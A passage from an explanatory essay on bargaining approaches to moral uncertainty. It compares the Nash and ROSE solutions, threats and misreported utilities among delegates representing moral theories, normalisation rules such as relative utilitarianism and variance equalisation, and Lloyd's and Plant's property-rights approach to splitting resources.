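| Destroys 400, but only if delegate 2 chooses X | (40, 50) | (35, 55) |

An unconditional button doesn't affect the ROSE value because it makes X and Y worse by the same amount. Delegate 1 would still have to pay 10 to get Y, and pressing the button would only reduce the total. Under the CoCo value, by contrast, delegate 2 pays more and more to avoid the harm.

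The last row shows a problem with the ROSE value that its author acknowledges. If the button works only when delegate 2 chooses X, then Y becomes delegate 2's best option without any payment. Delegate 1 saves the 10 when it goes first, which is half the time, so it gains 5 on average. It would gain no more by destroying 4,000 instead of 400. A delegate can therefore still gain from conditional threats under ROSE, but the gain is limited by what it wants from the other delegate and is not proportional to the harm. The author later reported another candidate that avoids the problem, but had not finished working it out.

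In a bargaining problem, the disagreement point affects a ROSE solution only by limiting how much each delegate can demand. Suppose two delegates are dividing 100 units and each gets 0 if they disagree. If delegate 1 threatens to make the disagreement point (−10, −40), the split stays at 50–50, because delegate 1 could already demand all 100 units without leaving delegate 2 below 0. But if delegate 2 has an alternative worth 30 and delegate 1 has none, delegate 1 can demand at most 70, and the ROSE solution is 35–65. If delegate 1 can destroy that alternative, the split becomes 50–50, and threatening further harm to delegate 2 gains delegate 1 nothing.

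The ROSE value is efficient and gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, but never more than the most it could get without payments. If payments are impossible, however, a bargaining problem may have several ROSE solutions, and ROSE's author has not proved that every game has one. The proposal is promising but not yet a finished replacement for Nash.

### Are threats a legitimate part of bargaining?

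Some people think a theory of bargaining should account for threats. They argue that a party's power to harm others is as much a part of its bargaining position as its power to help them, and that real parties may not abide by a solution that ignores this. If delegate 1 can get 65 units by threatening, it has little reason to accept an arbitrator who always gives it 50. On this view, threats seem ugly mainly because people care about one another, which their utilities already reflect, or because they have existing agreements not to harm each other, which they reached by bargaining.

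This argument is serious when the delegates represent states or companies, but much weaker when they represent moral theories. Only the person who is uncertain about morality could carry out a threat, and they would have to do something bad even by the standards of the theory making the threat. It is hard to see why being able to do that should change what they ought to do. Among real parties, rewarding threats also gives each one a reason to invest in new ways of harming the others.

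### Threats by coalitions

With three or more delegates, a coalition may threaten to leave the negotiations and reach its own agreement. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the Nash solution to allow for such threats. Their solution still subtracts each delegate's individual disagreement utility, but a coalition's threat rules out an agreement only if all its members would rather leave than accept it.

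Suppose three delegates divide 120 units and each would get 0 alone. The Nash solution gives them 40 each. If delegates 1 and 2 could share 70 units by leaving together, nothing would change, because they already get 80. But if delegate 1 could secure 30 alone, it would get 60 and the others 30 each, even though 30 is less than the 40 it already gets.

If delegates 1 and 2 could share 100 units in any way they liked, they would have to get at least 100 between them, and the solution would be (50, 50, 20). Vohra and Ray also require a breakaway group to divide its gains by the same rule. The pair would then have to split the 100 units equally, so giving one of them 50 is enough to stop the pair from breaking away. The solution becomes (50, 35, 35) or (35, 50, 35). Delegate 3 gets more because the pair can no longer threaten to divide the 100 units in whatever way would make both of them better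 off.

In this approach, large threats by coalitions matter only if they make the current agreement unacceptable to the group. The older model in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* gives threats a more active role because every set of players chooses a joint threat before a rule determines the settlement. For games with payments, two axioms lead to a single rule closely related to the Shapley value (a player's average contribution to the group over all the orders in which the players could join).

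### Misstating utilities

Nash assumed in 1950 that each party fully knows the other's preferences, so nobody could gain by misreporting them. If the solution relies on what the delegates report, scale invariance ensures only that a delegate gains nothing by multiplying all its utilities by a constant.

A delegate can still gain by pretending to be harder to satisfy. In the earlier division of 100 units between a delegate with linear utility and one with utility 1 − exp(−y), the Nash solution gives the second, satiable delegate 4.6 units. If that delegate claims its utility is linear too, it gets 50. Its true utility rises by only about 0.01, from 0.99 to almost 1, while the other delegate loses nearly half its units.

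The floor derived earlier limits the damage, since it guarantees the linear delegate at least 50 units on average, whatever the other delegate claims.

Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that this incentive is general when two parties divide a single good. They assumed that reported utilities must rise with the amount of the good and can't have increasing returns. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, each party then does best by claiming linear utility, whatever the other claims. For Nash, this follows from the elasticity rule, because a linear gain has the highest elasticity possible without increasing returns. If both claim linear utility, they divide the good equally.

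With unequal credences, the same lies would produce shares proportional to credence, which Kaczmarek and colleagues find attractive anyway. So when every delegate exaggerates, the best liar does not get the largest share, but the Nash solution can no longer respond to real differences in how useful resources are.

When there are several issues, a delegate can also lie about which ones it cares about. In Jenny's case, if both delegates are honest, the compromise is to let two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each delegate. Suppose the common-sense delegate claims that 90% of its concern is about the donation, when the true figure is 5%. The Nash solution then chooses the compromise with 56% probability. With the remaining 44% probability, Jenny lets two die and gives the money to homeless people. The common-sense delegate's true expected utility rises from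 9 to 9.4, and the utilitarian delegate's falls from 9 to 0.6.

If both delegates lie, the result may be less bad. In 1981, Joel Sobel studied two parties who know each other's true preferences, divide a fixed bundle of goods and report utilities without increasing returns. He showed that in some equilibria they get what they would have bought, given their true preferences, in a competitive market with equal incomes. In such a market, each of Jenny's delegates would spend its income on the issue it cares about most, which gives the same compromise as honest reporting.

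The floor helps explain why this can be stable. Suppose each delegate claims to care equally about both issues. The floor then guarantees each delegate half of its claimed gain, so its chances of getting its way on the two issues must add up to at least 100%. The other delegate can therefore do no better than win its own more important issue for certain, which it does under the compromise. However, on these reports the compromise ties with other outcomes, such as a coin toss between the delegates' favourite combinations, so Jenny has to break the tie in favour of the compromise. Other equilibria may be worse, so Sobel's result doesn't show that lying is harmless.

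### Can we require the delegates to be honest?

Deliberate lying seems to be a much smaller problem for moral uncertainty than for negotiations between people, because imaginary delegates have no private information. A person who takes a moral theory seriously can work out its utility function from the theory itself, without asking a delegate that has an interest in the answer.

A delegate's utilities can still be misstated when it represents a theory, because many theories don't say how quickly returns diminish or how to compare gambles. Someone has to fill in these details, and a person who favours one theory might choose the version of it that gets the most resources. Delegates that represent people or departments with their own budgets may also know things about their needs that nobody else can check.

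Making the reports binding would help. Suppose that, with a small probability, the arbitrator chooses for the satiable delegate between 50 units for certain and a 51% chance of 100, according to the delegate's reported utility. If the delegate has claimed linear utility, it gets the gamble, and its true expected utility is about 0.51 instead of almost 1. In the example with 100 units, a probability of just over 2% for this test is enough to make the lie unprofitable, because the delegate has very little to gain from the extra units. A delegate whose returns diminish more slowly would gain more from lying and lose less from the gamble, so the test would have to be more frequent or offer a worse gamble.

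## Do rules that put all utilities on one scale cope better?

The usual alternative to bargaining is to put every delegate's utilities on one scale and choose the option with the highest weighted total. If the scale comes from outside the problem, a delegate whose possible gains keep growing eventually gets everything it wants. If the rule sets the scale from each delegate's own range or variance, the same growth can leave that delegate with nothing.

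### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's choices must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three conditions hold: every member evaluates lotteries by expected utility, the group does the same, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The last condition makes the group's utility depend only on its members' expected utilities. Since the group also follows expected utility, its utility must change in proportion to the probabilities, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) does this.

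The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying delegate 2's utilities by 1,000 and dividing its weight by 1,000 leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so choosing the weights means choosing how to compare the delegates' utilities.

Within a single problem, the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of gains. Each delegate's weight in the sum is its credence weight divided by its gain at the solution. This follows from the inequality used to derive the floor, since the sum of wᵢgᵢ/gᵢ* equals 1 at the Nash solution and is no higher anywhere else. In the running example, the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.5), so the weights are 0.5/0.75 (about 0.67) and 0.5/0.5 (1). Options A and C both total 1, and B totals 0.67. Every lottery between A and C also totals 1, so the sum alone can't identify the Nash lottery.

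The weights also change with the problem. In the earlier example, A is worth (0, 1), the compromise (9, 0.9) and B (M, 0), with disagreement at (0, 0). At equal credences, the Nash weights make one unit of delegate 2's utility count as much as 10 units of delegate 1's when M is 18, about 46 when M is 50, and 1,000 when M is 1,000. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* similarly inferred from Harsanyi's theorem that any bargaining result is equivalent to some normalisation of the theories' preferences, but that the normalisation may vary with the preferences and credences in the parliament.

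### A scale that comes from outside

Maximising expected choiceworthiness weights each theory by its credence and takes the comparison between theories as given. The next table compares this rule, at equal credences, with two rules that construct a scale. The common-scale results assume that the numbers above are already comparable. The variance column counts each of the three options once.

| M | Common scale | Equal ranges | Equal variances | Nash |
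|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | B | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
| 50 | B | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise 61%, B 39% |
| 1,000 | B | A and B tie | A | A 50%, B 50% |

On the common scale, the rule picks B once M exceeds 9.9, and delegate 2 gets nothing. A lower credence in delegate 1's theory only raises the threshold, to 99 at 1% credence and roughly a million at one in a million. If M has no upper limit, there is no best option, so the rule fails, as the Nash solution does. If M is limited, the rule still protects delegate 2 much less than the Nash solution does, because it guarantees no minimum.

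Such a rule has the advantage that adding an option never changes how it compares the existing options, because the exchange rate between the theories doesn't depend on which options are available. But that rate is hard to find. Pivato (2007) points out in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities don't supply it.

Defenders of the rule reply that expected utility theory is just as fanatical about ordinary, empirical uncertainty, so moral uncertainty raises no special problem. Plant answers with a pair of choices. In the first, you can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, you can save one life for certain or convert someone to a religion that teaches that a conversion is as valuable as saving a billion lives, and you think the religion has a one-in-a-million chance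 of being right. Expected choiceworthiness favours the second option by 1,000 to 1 in both choices. Plant thinks it is no mistake to gamble on the lives, because they would certainly be valuable if saved, but it is a mistake to attempt the conversion, because it is almost certainly worthless. Many people will share this intuition, but it doesn't settle how improbable a theory must be before we may discount it.

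### Equal ranges

Relative utilitarianism adds the delegates' utilities after rescaling each delegate's range to 1. An option worth 9 to delegate 1 counts as 0.9 if that delegate's best option is worth 10, but only as 0.009 if the best option is worth 1,000. The compromise therefore has a total of 1.8 when M is 10 and 0.909 when M is 1,000, while A and B each have a total of 1 in both cases. Above M = 90, A, B and every lottery between them tie for the highest total, so delegate 2's utility could be anything from 0 to 1.

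With unequal credences the tie disappears, and the rule chooses the more probable theory's favourite option. Suppose delegate 1's theory has 40% credence. At M = 10, the rule chooses the compromise, which is worth 9 to delegate 1. At M = 1,000, the weighted totals are 0.6 for A, about 0.54 for the compromise and 0.4 for B, so the rule chooses A. Improving delegate 1's favourite option has therefore reduced its utility from 9 to 0. Under the Nash solution, the same change raises delegate 1's expected utility from 9 to 400 and leaves delegate 2 with 0.6.

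If delegate 1's range is infinite, its utilities can't be rescaled. Treating every finite gain as a zero fraction of that range would leave the whole decision to delegate 2. This problem can arise even when the budget is finite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish rules that measure the range over the available options from "broad" rules that measure it over all possible options. A total utilitarian's range over all possible options is infinite, so a broad rule can't rescale the utilitarian's utilities even for a choice about a few small grants.

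Scaling utilities by their spread over the available options makes the result depend on which options are listed. In the example of Abdullah's grants, giving the delegates equal ranges favours disease eradication when only the three serious applications are listed. Adding the migraine research, which is worth −50 to the delegate that cares about all animals, widens that delegate's range from 10 to 70 if we measure from its worst option. On that delegate's scale, the advantage of disease eradication over cash transfers then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.07. The other delegate prefers cash transfers by 0.1, so cash transfers win. The same reversal occurs with equal variances and with Nash bargaining from the anti-utopia point over all options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest the same remedy for Nash bargaining and for rules that use one scale, which is to measure only along the Pareto frontier.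 They judge the two approaches roughly equal on this point.

### Equal variances

One rule equalises the variance of each delegate's utilities, which is their average squared distance from the mean. It does this by dividing the utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for this rule. It takes account of all the options instead of only the best and worst, so one extreme option has less effect when the list is long.

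In the example, the rule chooses the compromise until M reaches 90, where all three options tie. Above 90, it chooses A with certainty at equal credences. When M is very large, B wins only if delegate 1's theory has a credence of at least about 51%. Below that, the theory gets nothing.

The result also depends on how many variants of each option are listed. Suppose M is 1,000 and the list contains a hundred variants of A, delegate 2's favourite, that both delegates consider equally good. The extra copies change both standard deviations, and the rule now chooses B for certain. Equalising ranges instead avoids this problem, since copies don't change the best or worst option.

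Utilities with an infinite range can have a finite variance. Suppose delegate 1 values option n at n, for every positive whole number n, and the variance calculation gives option n a weight of 1/2ⁿ. The variance is then only 2, so the rule can rescale delegate 1's utilities and set an exchange rate with the other delegates' utilities. But option n still counts as n/√2, which has no upper limit, and the rule has no best option to choose. If option n is worth 2ⁿ instead, the variance is infinite, and dividing by its square root would reduce every finite difference to zero.

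### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

Despite these results, relative utilitarianism has strong axiomatic support when the feasible set is bounded. Pivato imagines an arbitrator who ranks whole bargaining solutions, instead of single outcomes, in a way that satisfies three axioms.

- **Global Pareto:** if one solution is at least as good as another for everyone in every problem, the arbitrator doesn't rank it lower, and ranks it higher if it is ever strictly better.
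- **Strong linearity:** mixing two solutions with the same third solution doesn't reverse their ranking, even if the mixing probabilities vary from problem to problem.
- **Dictatorship indifference:** the arbitrator is indifferent about which person always gets their greatest possible gain while everyone else stays at the disagreement point.

If the arbitrator can compare every pair of solutions, relative utilitarianism is at least as good as any other. Suppose an outcome gives two delegates 60% and 40% of their greatest gains. A lottery that makes the first delegate dictator with probability 60% and the second with probability 40% gives them the same expected utilities. The arbitrator considers the two dictatorships equally good, so an outcome's ranking depends on whether its fractions add up to more than 1, and by how much.

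In Pivato's other argument, people choose one solution for a long series of future problems, with an equal chance of occupying each position in them. For a certain class of random problems, relative utilitarianism gives them the highest expected utility of any scale-invariant solution. A plain sum would give them even higher expected utility if the utilities were comparable.

Peitler reaches the same rule from axioms closer to Nash's. He keeps efficiency, scale invariance and a form of symmetry, and requires independence only when removing options leaves the ideal point unchanged. He adds two axioms about lotteries and allows a solution to select several outcomes.

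- **No benefit of randomisation:** an outcome selected when lotteries are unavailable remains among those selected when they become available.
- **Convexity:** if lotteries are available and two outcomes are selected, so is every lottery between them.

The proof for two delegates is short. In the running example, the highest total is 1.3, at C.

1. Suppose that the delegates can choose only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.3) or (0.3, 1), without lotteries. Efficiency leaves the last two, and symmetry selects both.
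2. Now allow lotteries. Both outcomes remain selected, and so is every lottery between them. These are exactly the points with a total of 1.3.
3. The feasible set in the running example fits inside this larger set and has the same ideal point. It contains one of the selected points, C, so independence selects C.

To allow unequal weights, Peitler drops symmetry and adds a continuity axiom and an independence axiom for lotteries. Both his proof and Pivato's assume bounded feasible sets, so neither covers a delegate whose possible gains are infinite. Dictatorship indifference is also hard to accept if we can compare the two theories' best outcomes and one saves a million lives while the other saves ten.

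### Should a coin toss be better than both of its outcomes?

Peitler's main objection to the Nash solution uses his example of the indivisible item that two people want. The Nash solution ranks tossing a coin for the item above giving it to either person, but an arbitrator who follows expected utility can't prefer the coin toss to both outcomes. If u₁ and u₂ are the arbitrator's utilities for the two outcomes, the coin toss is worth u₁/2 + u₂/2, which can't be higher than both. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem. Relative utilitarianism ranks the coin toss and the two outcomes equally.

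The usual reply is that a coin toss is fairer because it gives each person a chance, so an arbitrator who cares about fairness should not follow expected utility here. Peitler thinks the toss appeals to us for reasons that a theory of bargaining should set aside. The loser may feel better about a public toss than about a direct decision, but expected utility can count that as part of a better outcome. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend.

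He removes these reasons by imagining an unbiased arbitrator who doesn't know who the people are, and people who care only about who gets the item. He also replaces the toss with a device that destroys the item with probability c and otherwise gives it to either person with equal probability. If c is 98%, each person has a 1% chance of getting the item, and the product of their gains is 0.0001. Giving the item to either person outright makes the product zero, so the Nash solution ranks the device higher. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does too.

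This is a powerful objection to the Nash product, which ranks any chance for everyone above a certainty that leaves one person with nothing. It doesn't refute someone who would accept a small loss for fairness but not a large one. The reply from fairness seems weaker for moral theories anyway, since a decision can't wrong a theory. However, relative utilitarianism switches abruptly between options. If two theories favour opposite options and one has 51% credence, the option it favours is chosen for certain.

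### Two issues at unequal credences

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* gives an example of how bargaining and normalisation differ when there is something to trade. A person will have to choose either between A and B or between C and D (the letters here label new options), and each choice has probability 1/2. Theory 1 prefers A to B and C to D, and cares twice as much about the first choice. Theory 2 has the opposite preferences and cares twice as much about the second.

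The theories are mirror images, so any rule that sets their scales from the structure of their preferences must treat them alike. Theory 1 can assign 2 to A, 1 to C, and 0 to B and D. Theory 2 then assigns 2 to D, 1 to B, and 0 to A and C. If p is the credence in theory 1, the credence-weighted sum is higher for A than for B when 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3. It is higher for C than for D when p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3. The rule is indifferent between C and D at exactly 2/3, and it jumps from D to C as p rises past that point.

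Now let the theories bargain on equal terms from the random-dictator point. With 2/3 credence, theory 1's expected utility there is 2/3 × (2 + 1)/2 = 1, and theory 2's is 1/3 × (2 + 1)/2 = 1/2. They agree on A for the first choice. If they choose C over D with probability y, theory 1 gets 1 + y/2 and theory 2 gets 1 − y. The product of the gains is

(y/2) × (1/2 − y),

which is greatest at y = 1/4. The participant who worked this out concluded that bargaining differs from every structural normalisation. At 2/3 itself the difference is subtle, because a 25% chance of C has the same normalised total as C or D. It becomes obvious at other credences. The table gives the probability of choosing C over D.

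| Credence in theory 1 | Structural normalisation | Equal bargaining from the random-dictator point | Credences as exponents, from the anti-utopia point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/3 | Any | 25% | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 32.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 100% | 55% | 40% |
| 90% | 100% | 77.5% | 70% |

If we use the credences both in the disagreement point and as exponents, the probability at 2/3 is 1/3 instead of 1/4. In all the bargaining versions, the probability changes gradually with the credence, so a small error in the credence has only a small effect. The normalised sum has the advantage of giving a definite answer without a lottery, except at the threshold.

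### Splitting a charitable budget

Many people who are torn between two causes want to give something to each. Expected choiceworthiness rarely recommends this. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose each theory thinks a dollar does five times as much good for its own cause as for the other. If h% of the money goes to global health, the expected value is

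0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h,

so the donor should give everything to global health. Splitting the money can be best if returns diminish, but with constant returns it is at most tied with giving everything to one cause.

As in James's case, the Nash solution from the anti-utopia point divides the money in proportion to credence, but it ranks a 60–40 lottery for the whole budget equally high. This is because it calculates each theory's expected utility first, then adds the logarithms of the theories' gains, weighted by credence. It therefore penalizes one theory doing worse than another on average, but not a gamble that leaves every theory's expected utility unchanged.

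A simpler example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows this type of aversion. One act gives two equally probable theories utilities of (2, 1) if a coin lands heads and (1, 2) if it lands tails. Another act gives (2, 1) either way. If the two theories' utilities are comparable, the acts have the same expected choiceworthiness. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution picks the first act because its product of expected utilities is higher, at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against 2 × 1 = 2.

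Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who object to the lottery, consider the defence that if many donors randomise, the causes will receive about the right shares overall. They reply that this solves a problem of coordination between donors and doesn't explain what one uncertain person should do. Lloyd is less sure that the indifference is implausible.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's tentative verdict against bargaining in their 2019 draft rested on this indifference and the small-worlds problem. They thought the most plausible reason to disagree was fanaticism, since the Nash solution is somewhat better at preventing improbable theories from controlling decisions, although they can still do so from some disagreement points. In the published 2024 article, they call it an open question whether bargaining or expected choiceworthiness with structural normalisation is better. This more cautious verdict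 seems right when possible gains are very large. Equalising ranges or variances stops an improbable theory from taking over, but can do so by leaving a theory with 40% credence nothing.

### Giving each theory its own resources

Plant and Lloyd avoid a common scale by giving each theory's agent a share of the person's money and time in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The agent can spend its share or trade it. In Lloyd's example, global health gets 60% of the money because neither agent would gain from a trade.

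The Nash solution depends on the curvature of the utilities, but this result doesn't. Suppose the theory that favours global health is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the fraction of the money it receives, while the other theory's utility is linear. By the first theory, 36% of the money for certain is as good as a 60% chance of all of it. With credences as exponents, the Nash solution gives that theory about 50% of the money when the disagreement point is random dictator and about 43% when it is anti-utopia. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should receive less money because it is more cautious about gambles. His approach also covers theories that don't follow expected utility, because its rule for setting the terms of trade doesn't need von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

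A theory gets no extra resources for having an unbounded utility function. If a theory has one-in-a-million credence and the budget is $1 million, its agent controls $1, however much value the theory assigns to spending the rest. Plant applies the same reasoning to demanding theories. Someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away a large part of their resources would give roughly 10%, whereas expected choiceworthiness might require them to give nearly everything.

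Trade makes the approach more flexible than a fixed split. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is choosing a career and how to donate. According to one theory, the world most needs her to work on climate research, while according to the other, it most needs her money for global health. The first theory's agent can buy some of the second agent's working hours with its own wealth and wages. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research and gives all her donations to global health. If a research career has to be full-time, the first agent may be unable to afford the remaining hours, and both agents may prefer that she earn money and divide her donations.

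The approach is less convincing when there is nothing to divide. For a choice between separate options, Lloyd uses a lottery to pick the theory that decides, with each theory's chance proportional to its credence. In a case like the earlier one about eating meat, Plant rejects both a lottery and a smaller portion of meat, because they ignore how much more is at stake for the theory that condemns eating it. He suggests that the agents trade over time, with the person eating a salad now and doing more charity work later. That works only if the other theory has enough at stake in a later decision. The agents also have to agree on terms, so whenever a trade would benefit them both, we still have to choose between bargaining solutions.
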